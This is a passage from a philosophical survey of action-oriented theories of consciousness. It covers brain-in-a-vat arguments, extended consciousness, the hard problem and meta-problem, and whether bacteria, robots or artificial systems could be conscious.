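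O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Sins of omission and commission*, argue that dreams and hallucinations show that brain activity is sometimes enough for visual experience. Clark points out that it doesn't follow that brain activity is always enough. Similarly, the fact that some experiences don't involve the auditory cortex doesn't mean that none do.

### What would the vat have to do?

In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what engineers would have to build to keep a brain in a vat working normally.

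- They would need to supply blood or something like it. Active nerve cells need more blood in their immediate area, so the supply would have to respond to the brain's needs from place to place and moment to moment.
- Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain, so the engineers couldn't plan the supply in advance. The brain and the vat would have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.
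- The vat would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and change the signals correctly whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. There are far too many possible sequences to store. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably the only solution is to give the brain real sensors and moving parts that it can control.

The finished device would maintain itself and explore its surroundings. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that it would be a substitute body in a world, so the thought experiment still includes both a body and a world.

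The third step is open to question, since a computer might generate only the part of a simulated world that the brain was exploring. The brain would then need something that responded like a world, but not an actual world. The first two steps show that the brain needs constant support, which Block can accept. A patient on a heart-lung machine needs something to do the heart's work, but this doesn't make the heart part of the patient's thoughts.

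Thompson and Cosmelli accept that experiences might differ only when brain states differ. Their main claim is that we can't explain the brain's activity separately from the body's. But they also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which could go through its usual motions without digesting anything. Digestion by definition happens to food, whereas the dispute is about whether experience similarly happens between an organism and its surroundings.

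They have a better answer to Prinz. When researchers find brain activity that distinguishes seeing a face from seeing a house, the people in the scanner are already awake. The activity may explain what they are conscious of, but it isn't enough to make anyone conscious. Being awake depends on deep brain structures that exchange signals with the body's hormonal and immune systems. This is a reason to consider the body when explaining why a creature is conscious at all, but it doesn't support the sensorimotor theory's claim that looking and reaching are part of what seeing is like.

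Clark rejects the extended view but thinks the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment can't refute it. If someone lost the brain area that detects motion and a machine in the vat replaced it, they might see motion again, but we wouldn't conclude that this area plays no part in how other people see motion. If the vat argument worked, a single nerve cell attached to a sufficiently complicated vat would show that the rest of the brain is unnecessary. The vat's contribution may be essential if it does everything the body and the world normally do, and if it does less, the brain may not work normally.

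### Can a brain be unplugged?

Hurley noticed that the thought experiment assumes we can disconnect a brain from its surroundings, connect it to different ones, and keep its activity the same. In one of her examples, which Facchin and Negro simplify in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, a woman sits in a white room with a black ball on her right. Her twin sits in a similar room with the ball on the left, but wears lenses that swap left and right. While they sit still, their brains can be in the same state and the ball can look the same to both. When each reaches to the right, only the first woman touches the ball, so their brain states and experiences diverge. To keep their experiences the same while they act, we would have to make their surroundings the same.

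The example shows that it is hard to keep two active people's brains alike in different places. But Block also expects their experiences to differ once their brains do. If a device touched the twin's fingertips at the right moment, their brains might stay alike. Hurley could say that the device stood in for the ball, which leads back to the problem with the vat.

Noë makes a stronger claim, that a duplicate of a person's brain at a single moment would have no experience, because experience is an activity that takes time. Clark replies that we can imagine the duplicate brain lasting as long as necessary and changing in the same way as the original. Noë's best answer is that some sequences of brain activity may be impossible without the world. Perhaps only rolling a wine around the tongue can produce its exact flavour. Clark considers this the most promising argument for extended consciousness.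 But even if Noë is right about the wine, rolling it around the tongue might merely be the only way to cause the right brain activity.

Di Paolo distinguishes two views of mastery. On the first, mastery is "in-the-head", meaning that we can identify it with states of the perceiver's own internal organisation, such as the predictive model Seth describes. On the second, it is "not-just-in-the-head", because it exists partly in how the perceiver and the world fit together. Di Paolo favours the second view, but someone who accepts the first can agree with O'Regan and Noë that mastery is part of what an experience is like, and with Block that the experience is in the brain. This third position seems to be the most defensible form of the character claim, because it keeps the link between experience and possible action without implying that a tomato is part of the experience of seeing it.

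### Is the body too slow?

Clark has long argued that the mind can extend beyond the head. In 1998 he and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could hold some of the beliefs of Otto, an imagined man with memory loss who relies on it. But Clark doesn't think this applies to experience, because of timing. According to some theories, the brain produces a unified experience by coordinating distant groups of nerve cells to within a few milliseconds. Muscles and limbs have mass and can't move that quickly, so they act as a low-pass filter, which passes on slow changes but blocks fast ones. If experience depends on such fast coordination, the body can influence it but can't take part in producing it.

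Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye much faster than the brain builds up coordinated activity, so the body doesn't always slow things down. They add that wakefulness changes slowly, even if particular sights and sounds come and go quickly. Clark's argument also needs the further premise that only the fast processes produce experience. But a mechanism can include slow parts, as a pendulum clock includes wheels that turn far more slowly than the pendulum swings. Clark himself accepts that slow hand gestures can be part of reasoning.

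Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, objects that the argument would no longer hold after foreseeable advances in technology. Clark agrees that a fast enough connection between brains and machines could change the conclusion. So if the argument works, it shows where the machinery of human experience is, but doesn't show that it must be there.

### Markov blankets and the boundary of the mind

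Supporters of predictive processing also disagree about this question, and many approach it through Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of states that screens off a system from its surroundings. For the engineers steering the submarine around the Titanic, the displays and controls form something like a blanket, because the wreck affects the engineers only through the displays and the engineers affect the wreck only through the controls.

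Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, draws the boundary between mind and world around the brain. He imagines someone who sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. If a friend suggests that a hoaxer made the print, the person can't answer by appealing to the burglar, and has to look for other evidence. Hohwy argues that the brain as a whole is in a similar position but has no other evidence, because everything it can learn about the world, or about the rest of the body, reaches it through the senses. It therefore has to infer what lies beyond them, which is why he places the mind inside the boundary.

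This account of the limits of the brain's evidence is convincing, but it supports a conclusion about experience only if experience consists in the brain's inferences. Noë and Thompson deny that it does.

Clark agrees with Hohwy that the machinery of experience is probably in the head, but he doesn't think Markov blankets show this. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), he argues that living things have many such boundaries and that the boundaries can move. A caterpillar changes the boundary between itself and its surroundings when it forms a cocoon. The philosophers Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein draw a stronger conclusion in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, on The Brains Blog. They say we can place a blanket around Otto and his notebook, and around a spider and its web, because the spider maintains the web and uses it to sense and catch prey.

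There are Markov blankets around cells, brains, people and perhaps spiders with their webs, so we need some other reason to choose one as the boundary of the mind. Facchin argues that using Markov blankets to decide whether the mind extends is therefore circular.

### Culture shock

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, offer a case in which they think experience extends into the world. At 13, Eva Hoffman moved from Poland to Vancouver, where she felt so lost that she wrote "I don't really exist". They call the feeling she had lost "phenomenal attunement", the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture. They measure the lack of it as

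D_KL[P* ‖ Po],

which is the difference between the person's expectations, P*, and the practices around them, Po. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Eva expects friends to drop in uninvited on 90 per cent of weekends. If they do so in Poland, the difference is zero. If it happens on only 20 per cent of weekends in Vancouver, the difference is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

Now imagine that Eva is still in Poland and a twin with an identical brain is in Vancouver. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein say that only the twin experiences culture shock. The two brains are the same, so the difference in experience must lie in how each woman is connected to the surrounding culture.

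But the difference is already 1.15 while the twin is asleep on her first night in Canada. She feels out of place only when people start to behave in ways she doesn't expect, and by then her brain and Eva's have received different signals. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply that we shouldn't look for experience in the state of a brain at one moment. They think experience depends on processes that unfold over time, including cultural ones, just as water has its familiar properties only because its molecules keep joining and separating. But as Clark's answer to Noë suggests, a process can take a long time and still happen entirely in the brain.

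Kirchhoff and Kiverstein suggest separating the parts of an experience from its background causes by changing one thing and seeing whether the experience changes. If someone showed Eva a Polish neighbourhood in Vancouver, she would probably feel more at home, so by this test the culture around her is part of her experience. The test does distinguish causes that specifically affect how she feels from background causes such as the oxygen she breathes. But a painkiller also specifically affects how someone feels, and it isn't part of the relief.

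Facchin and Negro object that people can depend on their surroundings for a skill without the skill being outside them. A weightlifter needs barbells to become and stay strong, but the strength is in the muscles. They also argue that Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's way of drawing the boundary includes too much. Two people playing a game predict each other's moves and tend to synchronize, so it seems that a single Markov blanket should surround them both and they should briefly form one conscious system. In *Commentary on “Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness”*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein maintain that these objections don't damage their case.

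### Could any observation decide?

Suppose engineers put a perfect duplicate of someone's brain in a vat. Its activity would match the original's, so it would send the same speech signals and give the same reports. Block would probably believe the reports. Noë could say that the vat was acting as a body and a world, or that the duplicate was reporting experiences it didn't have. If the two brains' activity diverged instead, both philosophers would expect the experiences to differ. So the experiment couldn't settle their disagreement.

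Researchers could still test some of the claims these arguments depend on. Noë's suggestion about the tongue would be wrong if they could produce the full flavour of a wine by stimulating the brain of someone whose mouth was empty and still. Clark's argument from timing would fail if people had normal experiences without precise coordination between their nerve cells.

A more ambitious experiment would record every signal that reached a person's brain during a minute of exploring a room, then play the signals back to the same brain. If the brain's activity soon diverged from the original, this would suggest that the brain needs surroundings that respond to it. If the activity stayed the same and the person reported the same experience, the experience wouldn't require the world to respond at the time. INTREPID's replay of a moving face is a very simple version of this test. But even if the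 brain did need a responsive world, the world might only cause the experience rather than be part of it.

The premise about explanation may be easier to test. Researchers might be able to predict from brain recordings that using a new device would feel more like seeing than touching, without knowing what the device detected or how its user moved. That would undermine Hurley and Noë's claim that only the whole loop explains why the senses feel different. If the predictions worked only when the researchers also knew how the user's movements changed the signals, Hurley and Noë would have much better evidence that explanations of experience must include the world. Block could accept this and still deny that the world is part of the experience, just as a football match explains what is on a television without being inside it.

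## Do these accounts explain why there is experience at all?

Whether experience happens in the brain or extends into the world, we can still ask why it happens at all. Hurley and Noë divide the explanatory gap into three. Suppose someone is looking at a ripe tomato:

- *The intermodal gap*: why is the activity in their brain an experience of seeing and not of touching?
- *The intramodal gap*: why does the tomato look red and not green?
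- *The absolute gap*: why does the activity come with any experience?

The intermodal and intramodal gaps are comparative, because they concern why a person has one experience instead of another. Hurley and Noë try to narrow only these two gaps and set the absolute gap aside. *Neural dominance, neural deference, and sensorimotor dynamics* (2007) makes the same division and links the absolute gap to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but experience nothing.

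Hurley and Noë imagine a microscopic alien landing in the visual system. However closely it watched the nerve cells, it couldn't tell whether they were producing an experience of red, some other visual experience, or no experience. On their account, we understand more once we also know how the signals change as the person moves. This explanation works best for the intermodal gap, because looming, blocking and viewpoint distinguish seeing from touching. It works less well for colour. Hurley and Noë accept that a sensorimotor pattern may only partly reveal what an experience is like, and the men who wore colour-swapping goggles got used to new patterns without red things coming to look red again.

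Dung, in *Against the explanatory argument for enactivism*, denies that sensorimotor theories have an advantage even here. Noë argues that we should prefer a theory on which the physical basis of an experience makes its character intelligible, and that skilful interaction does this while brain activity doesn't. Dung replies that this argument compares bare facts about nerve cells with a whole theory of skill, and that bare facts about limbs, objects and nerve signals would be just as unhelpful without the concept of mastery.

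Dung thinks a neural theory explains just as much if it can use its own concepts too. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental representation becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. Suppose cells whose function is to detect red fire strongly enough for their signal to reach all these processes. The cells' function then explains why the person experiences red, and the signal's wide availability explains why the experience is conscious.

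This is a good reply to the claim that *only* interaction can make the character of experience intelligible. It is less convincing about the difference between the senses. People can both see and feel that a ball is round, so cells in visual and touch areas may detect the same feature. Dung says such a cell counts as visual because it is embedded in the visual cortex. But in people who lost their sight early and read Braille, activity in the visual cortex contributes to feelings of touch. Dung could answer that those cells now have a different role. But to describe that role, we would probably have to mention the moving finger, as Hurley and Noë recommend.

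### Could your red be my green?

In the inverted spectrum thought experiment, two people use colour words in the same way, but one sees ripe tomatoes as the other sees grass. Philosophers have long wondered whether this is possible. If two people's colour experiences could have the same structure of similarities and differences but differ in quality, explaining that structure would not fully explain the experiences' quality.

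Let d(x, y) be how different two colours look. An inversion f can go unnoticed only if it preserves every difference:

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that red and green both differ from blue by 6. Someone who saw red and green swapped would make the same comparisons as everyone else. But if red differs from blue by 7 and green by 4, this person would say that a tomato differs from the sky by 4, while everyone else would say 7, so the inversion would be detectable.

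The psychologist Stephen Palmer has argued that human colour experience is uneven in this way. Silverman relies on this unevenness to rule out a simple swap, but it doesn't rule out a uniform change, such as every colour looking slightly darker. We can also imagine a creature whose experiences are spaced like our colours but are unlike anything we have ever seen. Similarly, we can't learn what cities look like from a table of the distances between them.

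Hurley and Noë don't claim that an inversion is inconceivable. They predict that, as with reversing goggles, the same know-how will bring the same experiences, and admit that this may be hard to verify. Structure clearly limits what an experience can be like. To show that structure fully determines it, a theorist would have to show that there is nothing more to red than its place among the other colours, which is the point in dispute. Even then, the theory would explain which experiences a conscious creature has, but not why it is conscious, since a paint-matching machine could use the same map of colour differences without being conscious.

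### The argument from structure and function

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives a general reason to expect this result. Applied to action-oriented theories, the argument runs as follows:

1. Action-oriented theories explain at most structure and function.
2. An explanation of structure and function doesn't entail that there is any experience.
3. So action-oriented theories leave the existence of experience unexplained.

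"Structure" here means how physical things are arranged and change in space and time, not the structure of experience. "Function" means a causal role, especially in producing behaviour. The first premise fits the theories well. Sensorimotor contingencies are relations between movement and stimulation, mastery and cognitive access are abilities, free energy is a quantity that a system reduces, and self-production is a way of organising chemical reactions.

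An enactivist might object that the lived body is more than structure and function, since someone experiences it from within. That may be true, but a theory that starts with a body that already has experiences can't use that body to explain why there is experience at all. Chalmers would call such a theory nonreductive, because it treats consciousness as fundamental.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. One argument for it is that zombies seem conceivable. We can describe a creature that explores, speaks and regulates its temperature exactly as we do, and find no contradiction in adding that it feels nothing. Chalmers thinks zombies probably couldn't exist under the actual laws of nature, but the argument requires only that the physical description doesn't by itself rule them out.

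In another argument, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Sensorimotor theorists can naturally answer that she gains a skill rather than a fact. She knew all about seeing red as someone might know all about cycling from books. This is plausible, but Mary also seems to find out what red things had looked like to other people all along.

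If both premises are true, action-oriented theories may still be correct about everything they are meant to explain. To conclude that experience is non-physical, Chalmers needs the further premise that whatever we can't explain physically isn't physical. The replies below reject the demand for a further explanation, try to meet it, or put it off.

### Rejecting the question

O'Regan and Noë argue that their objection to neural rhythms also applies to any other mechanism that is supposed to generate experience, and conclude that it is a mistake to look for one. On their view, seeing is a way of acting, so nothing has to produce the experience in addition to the activity, just as no organ produces dancing in addition to the steps.

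Silverman connects this with Gilbert Ryle's idea of a category mistake. In Ryle's example, a visitor sees a university's colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the university is. O'Regan has also argued that explaining consciousness is partly a matter of definition, and that the task "melts away" once we have decided which ways of acting to call conscious.

Ryle's visitor can stop asking about the university because anyone who understands how the colleges and libraries work together can see that there must be one. A full description of someone's skilful looking doesn't make it obvious in the same way that the person experiences anything. This is a problem for the comparison. O'Regan and Noë can call the question confused only if they assume that the second premise of the argument is false. Their own objection to brain mechanisms also applies to their theory, because we can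 ask why exploring with mastery and cognitive access should feel like anything.

Hutto and Erik Myin argued in 2013, and Michael Kirchhoff and Hutto in 2016, that experience is *identical* with certain activity of an organism. If so, there is no explanatory gap between them, because a gap requires two things. We can ask for evidence that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but once we know he was, it makes no sense to ask why Twain was present whenever Clemens was. Likewise, if feeling a sponge's softness is the same thing as engaging with it in a certain way, there is nothing to explain about why the two occur together.

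Defenders of this view still have to explain why experience and activity seem like two things. Silverman describes Myin's answer, which draws on Merleau-Ponty's observation that when we touch one hand with the other, we can experience the touched hand as an object or as part of our own living body, but not as both at once. Similarly, we can regard an activity as something we are doing or as something a body is doing. Zombies then seem conceivable because we can think of the bodily activity without thinking of it as lived.

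This explains why a true identity might surprise us, but other scientific identities aren't brute facts. If we know how H₂O molecules behave, we can work out that large numbers of them will flow, freeze and fill lakes, and therefore that they make up water. But nobody has worked out from a description of bodily activity that the activity must be felt. Block could equally say that experience is identical with a brain state and that this identity needs no explanation. So the reply defends an action-oriented theory against the hard problem without giving us a reason to prefer it. That reason has to come from how well the theory explains the differences between experiences.

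In *Bayesing qualia*, Clark, Friston and Wilkinson ask why creatures like us are so puzzled by qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as redness, rather than why we have them. Chalmers calls their question the meta-problem of consciousness. It is easier than the hard problem because it concerns only what people say and do.

Their solution starts by treating the brain as a predictive system with many levels. Suppose an animal sees a predator's red beak. It needs to infer the redness quickly and with great confidence, because hesitating could be fatal. The cause of the redness is less certain, since it could be a beak, a trick of the light or part of a dream. More advanced creatures can keep the redness fixed while they consider these explanations. They then come to regard redness as certain and special, and wonder how it could be part of the physical world. On this view, redness is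 real, but the brain infers it, just as it infers the beak.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, add a social cause. They argue that people have an unusually strong desire to be understood, and invented words and pictures partly for this purpose. But experience contains far more detail than words can convey. Fernando and colleagues estimate that each optic nerve carries about 10 million bits a second, whereas someone reading silently takes in about 190. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is nearly five. They argue that because no description captures the whole experience, people conclude that no explanation could either.

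That may be why people find experiences hard to describe, but it doesn't explain why experience seems so hard to fit into the physical world. Nobody could fully describe the movement of a waterfall, yet people don't suspect that the waterfall is non-physical. The experience of an expanse of plain red contains very little detail but seems as mysterious as any other. Clark and colleagues' account deals better with plain red because it depends on certainty rather than detail.

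Both accounts face the difficulty that a zombie would be just as puzzled as we are, and for the same reasons. One could respond that if our brains would make us believe in a hard problem whether or not there was one, we shouldn't trust the belief. This is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on intuitions about zombies. But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false, and Fernando and colleagues admit that their account neither proves nor disproves that the gap exists. To reject the hard problem, one would also have to argue that explaining the puzzlement leaves nothing else to explain.

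### Trying to answer it

Silverman takes the absolute gap more seriously and divides it into two problems. The easy one is to find out in a principled way which physical features make a creature conscious, and the hard one is to explain how any physical feature could do so.

Silverman's answer to the easy problem builds on O'Regan's view that a driver absorbed in conversation lacks cognitive access to the road. Silverman defines this access as the whole person's readiness to act on what they see, above all by telling someone about it. Many philosophers would instead define it as the brain making an inner representation available for reasoning. Silverman thinks a sensorimotor theorist can't accept that definition, because it would again leave the link between brain states and experience unexplained.

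Silverman borrows an account of language from Maturana and Varela. Animals can coordinate their behaviour using learned signals that have no natural connection to what they signal. This becomes language when a community keeps reshaping its signals by using them. Thought is then a shortened, silent form of the same activity. A driver who is ready to say or think "that car is braking" sees the car consciously. This readiness changes how the driver sees, rather than adding a separate process that monitors the seeing. For creatures without language, Silverman suggests that deliberate control of attention may support a simpler kind of consciousness.

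This gives sensorimotor theorists a clearer account of access. But someone who is completely paralysed can't report anything. Silverman says they are still disposed to speak, because they would do so if the paralysis ended. A dead person would also speak if they were alive again, so Silverman distinguishes the two by whether the right brain activity is present. The account therefore relies on brain activity to determine who is conscious when there is no interaction, which is awkward for a theory that identifies consciousness with skilled interaction.

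To solve the hard problem, Silverman argues that zombies are impossible:

1. What it is like to be a creature is just its perceiving and thinking, described from its own point of view.
2. A zombie would perceive and think as we do.
3. So a description of its perceiving and thinking from its own point of view wouldn't be empty, as it would be for a rock.
4. So there would be something it is like to be a zombie, which contradicts the definition of a zombie.

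Silverman expects critics to say that his argument assumes what it needs to prove, because they think only a conscious creature has a point of view in the relevant sense. He presents the argument as a rival intuition. He also concedes that a creature's perceiving and thinking, described from its point of view, might not deserve to be called conscious. The absent-minded driver may be an example. If it doesn't deserve the name, the argument shows only that zombies would have minds, not that they would be conscious.

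For borderline cases, Silverman recommends choosing whichever definition of consciousness is most useful, as biologists might when deciding whether viruses are alive. This is reasonable if we know everything about the case except which word to use. But if a patient can't move or speak during an operation, whether they are in pain doesn't seem to depend on which definition we find useful.

Solms and Friston hold that feeling is what self-regulation is like from within. They accept that science may be unable to solve the hard problem in its metaphysical form, but they offer a scientific explanation of how and why feeling arises. They see the feeling and the brain activity that an observer can measure as two aspects of one underlying function. They compare this to memory, where the same laws explain both the experience of remembering an event and the behaviour of the cells that store it.

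However, people can use some memories, such as how to ride a bicycle, without experiencing them as memories. So Solms and Friston need to say which functions have a felt aspect. They identify consciousness with adjusting the precision of prediction errors, not with acting or revising expectations. In a simplified version of their mathematics, the free energy an organism can expect is

E[F] ≈ −½ ln ω,

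where ω is the precision. If ω rises from 1 to 4, expected free energy falls by ½ ln 4, or about 0.69 nats. Things are becoming more predictable, and on their account this feels good. If ω falls back to 1, uncertainty grows and feels bad.

This is a specific proposal about what feelings track, and it could explain why anxiety eases as soon as a plan starts to work, even before the danger has passed. But the equation would be the same if nobody felt anything. Solms and Friston concede that conscious feeling isn't the only conceivable way for an organism to register changes in uncertainty, just as legs aren't the only way to get about. But we can see how the structure of legs makes walking possible. If an unfelt process could track uncertainty equally well, the need to track it doesn't explain why ours is felt.

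They answer that their mechanism is sufficient for feeling, even if other mechanisms could do the same job. That might be true, but it needs support from outside the mathematics. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* considers several interpretations of closely related equations. One is reductive materialism, on which experience is entirely physical. Another is panprotopsychism, on which the basic constituents of the world have properties that aren't themselves experiences but can together make up experiences. The equations are the same on either interpretation, so we can't use them to decide which is right.

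### Putting the question off

In 1996 Varela proposed neurophenomenology as a remedy for the hard problem. He thought scientists needed a new way of working, rather than a new theory or extra ingredient, to close the gap between brain activity and experience. People would learn to describe their experiences carefully, and researchers would use these descriptions to interpret brain recordings. The recordings could also lead people to notice aspects of their experience they had missed, so the descriptions and recordings would constrain each other.

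Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues tried this in 2002 with four people who watched for a hidden three-dimensional shape to appear in a pattern of dots. The participants practised the task until they could describe how ready they had felt just before each shape appeared, for example steadily attentive or distracted. When the researchers grouped the trials by these descriptions, they found that patterns of coordinated brain activity differed between the groups. In an ordinary experiment, they might have averaged the trials and treated these differences as noise.

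The method is valuable even if people's descriptions are imperfect, because researchers can check whether the descriptions predict anything. But it connects reports of experience with brain activity and doesn't explain why the activity is felt. Kirchhoff and Hutto also object that looking for a bridge between the two kinds of description makes it seem as though there are two separate things to connect. Varela could reply that the gap will matter less as the descriptions fit together more closely. But this is a prediction about how scientists will feel, and they might stop worrying about the question even though nobody has answered it.

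Seth similarly recommends working on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the properties of conscious experience. For instance, a successful theory would explain why an afterimage seems less real than a tomato, predict how a change in the brain would alter the experience, and suggest ways to bring that change about. Seth expects the hard problem to shrink as this work progresses.

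Seth compares the study of consciousness to the study of life. Biologists once doubted that chemistry could explain living things, but their doubts faded as they explained growth, inheritance and metabolism one by one. Lundh notes that Seth thinks consciousness may likewise turn out to be a collection of different properties, each with its own mechanism, instead of a single quantity like temperature. If so, asking what consciousness *is* may be as unhelpful as asking which one ingredient makes things alive.

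People who accept Chalmers's argument can reply that growth and inheritance are functions, so explaining how organisms perform them was bound to be enough. If the second premise is true, explaining functions won't be enough for experience. Seth doesn't need to prove them wrong in advance, because he is betting that our sense of what needs explaining will change again as we learn more. But Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* distinguishes two ways this hope could fail. Consciousness might still seem mysterious even after we have a good scientific theory. And because we have only limited access to other people's experiences, we might be unable to tell which of several theories is the good one.

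Seth's *Being You* (2021) opens with a thought experiment that illustrates the second worry. As Lundh recounts it, a scientist offers to replace your brain with a machine that is its equal in every way and will never decay. Nobody watching you could tell the difference, but the scientist can't promise that you would experience anything. Seth suspects that you would refuse. The machine would give the same reports and responses to interventions as your brain, so it would pass any test based on Seth's programme. The programme could therefore explain a great deal about the experiences people have now without showing whether you would still have any after the replacement.

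## Which organisms and machines would these accounts count as conscious?

A theory that gave sufficient conditions for experience would let us work out whether Seth's replacement machine had any. We could also test the theory by applying it to other cases, such as bacteria, thermostats and robots. Its conditions are probably too weak if a thermostat meets them, and probably too strict if a newborn baby doesn't. Nobody can observe whether a thermostat feels anything, so our judgements about such cases could be wrong and the test isn't decisive.

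### Could all life be sentient?

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson argued that all living things have minds, but tentatively restricted feeling to animals with nervous systems. Thompson (2022) reconsiders that restriction in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*. "Sentient" here means able to have feelings, which are pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. The biologist Ernst Haeckel called the view that all organisms are sentient "biopsychism". The enactive argument for biopsychism is that every living thing is a sense-maker, meaning that it responds to what is good or bad for it, and that sense-making involves being attracted and repelled, which feels good or bad. If both claims are right, every living thing can feel.

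Thompson regards the added step as the problem. People's purposeful actions come with feelings, but it doesn't follow that a bacterium's do. The step would be more convincing if we couldn't explain what bacteria do without assuming they have feelings. Arthur Reber and František Baluška think we can't. They believe that cells without feelings would have had only fixed reflexes and couldn't have coped with a changing environment. They also note that anaesthetics affect some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia. But biologists can describe how a bacterium adjusts its swimming without mentioning feelings. Anaesthetics also affect cells in many ways, so a drug can stop a cell responding without removing a feeling.

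Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka object that minimal regulation is not enough for sentience. Many organisms detect departures from a safe state and correct them, and Ginsburg and Jablonka see no reason why this should require sentience. They call the assumption that it does "an axiom, not an argument". They add that people do many of the same things unconsciously. Thompson answers that an awake person's unconscious adjustments of posture are part of the life of a conscious animal, so they are little evidence about a bacterium. This is a fair answer, but it only removes a reason to deny that bacteria feel.

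Thompson also raises the more damaging problem that the immune system and insect colonies may be autonomous in the enactive sense, and so count as sense-makers, though we don't think of them as sentient individuals. If all life is sentient, something other than autonomy and sense-making must make it so.

Restricting sentience to animals is also hard to justify. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose looking for "unlimited associative learning" as a sign of consciousness. An animal with this ability links new combinations of sights, sounds or smells in open-ended chains, even when there are gaps in time between them. They find it in most vertebrates, octopuses and honeybees, but not in nematode worms. This would show that honeybees are conscious only if the cognitive abilities the learning requires are enough for feeling. Even then, its absence in nematodes wouldn't show that they lack consciousness.

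The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith looked at what bacteria do and concluded that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson, who watched the biologist Lynn Margulis's films of microbes, readily sees feeling there. Thompson still concludes that neither side has a compelling case, because we need a tested theory to find out how widespread sentience is, but we have to assume something about how widespread it is to test the theory.

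Free energy minimization is an even weaker basis for identifying conscious beings if it also describes things that don't maintain themselves. Wiese and Friston avoid this problem by denying that the free energy principle is a theory of consciousness. They treat the computations it specifies as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. On their view, artificial systems could be conscious, but simple systems and computers don't qualify just by performing these computations. This leaves open what else a system needs.

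### O'Regan's robot

O'Regan requires cognitive access so that missile-guidance systems and thermostats don't count as feeling anything. Without this requirement, the digestive system and plants would count too. If he required complexity and adaptability instead, economies would count.

O'Regan considers a robot that washes dishes. It detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, so it uses the sponge to wipe the plate. The robot is using its mastery of softness, but we wouldn't normally say that it was conscious of the softness. We still wouldn't say so if the robot displayed a message that it was checking for softness, because its dishwashing program could produce the message automatically.

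On O'Regan's account, a robot conscious of a sponge's softness would have to know what it was doing in a wider context. It would need to be able to turn its attention from the sponge to the heat of the water, a television in the background or tiredness in its limbs, and perhaps reflect that it would rather be reading a book. O'Regan argues that engineers could in principle build this access into a robot, because access is a capacity for certain kinds of behaviour. Bodiliness and grabbiness would give the robot's sensations their presence. He holds that feeling involves nothing more, so a robot with access, bodiliness and grabbiness would feel.

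In *Sensorimotor Theory, Cognitive Access and the 'Absolute' Explanatory Gap*, Loughlin quotes Clark and Toribio's example of a robot that plays ping-pong, which is a harder case than the missile. The robot learns its own sensorimotor contingencies and uses them to pursue simple goals, such as winning, though not by too many points. Clark and Toribio thought it would meet all the conditions O'Regan and Noë set in 2001, but found it implausible that the robot had even modest visual experience. They suggested keeping the theory as an account of how visual experiences get their content.

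O'Regan requires access to a wider context, which would probably exclude the ping-pong robot. But Loughlin points out that sensorimotor theorists have since described access more loosely, as the capacity to use one's interactions in planning, thought or speech. A machine could satisfy this more easily. Loughlin argues that neither version explains why there should be any experience.

The stricter version also risks counting too few creatures as conscious. O'Regan accepts that newborn babies and animals have less of the required access, so they do not consciously feel pain as adults do, if they feel it at all. He calls this uncomfortable and says we need other grounds for deciding whether to give babies anaesthetics. Many people would instead take it as evidence that the definition is wrong. A baby's pain seems to depend more on how bad it is for the baby than on what else the baby could think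 about. Paine (2014) also argues that O'Regan leaves out emotion, which a robot might need for the sense of self that his account requires.

### Must a conscious machine be alive?

Seth (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion about robots. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. Seth thinks that an organism's predictions ultimately serve to keep it alive, and that the work of staying alive continues inside its cells. For example, a nerve cell sometimes fires for no apparent reason, which may prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside it. If what a cell does for the brain is closely tied to how it survives, engineers may not be able to copy its role in the brain without also copying how it survives.

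Seth also suggests that the free energy minimised in metabolism and the free energy minimised in perception are in some physical sense the same. If so, a computer running a predictive algorithm would lack something that prediction has in a living brain. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and Seth argues that a simulated brain would be guaranteed to have experiences only if computation were enough for consciousness. He thinks artificial consciousness would require a machine that was in some relevant sense alive, though not necessarily carbon-based.

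This is a claim about what consciousness requires, so it doesn't establish whether bacteria are conscious. Seth suggests that some organisms may not need to combine many signals from the body and its surroundings to survive, and so may not be conscious. But the biochemist Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, proposes that the electrical potential across a bacterium's membrane, which its metabolism maintains, could be a physical basis for feeling.

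The weakest part of Seth's argument is the step from how prediction works in animals to how it must work in anything conscious. Even if animal brains can't separate prediction from metabolism, another system might be conscious without joining them. Several commentators attack this connection from different sides:

- Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a more biological view of consciousness, but thinks that extending predictive processing so far beyond perception is probably a wrong turn.
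- Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth describes may not be unique to living systems.
- *Steam-engine naturalism* criticises Seth's use of predictive processing and the free energy principle to rule out artificial consciousness.
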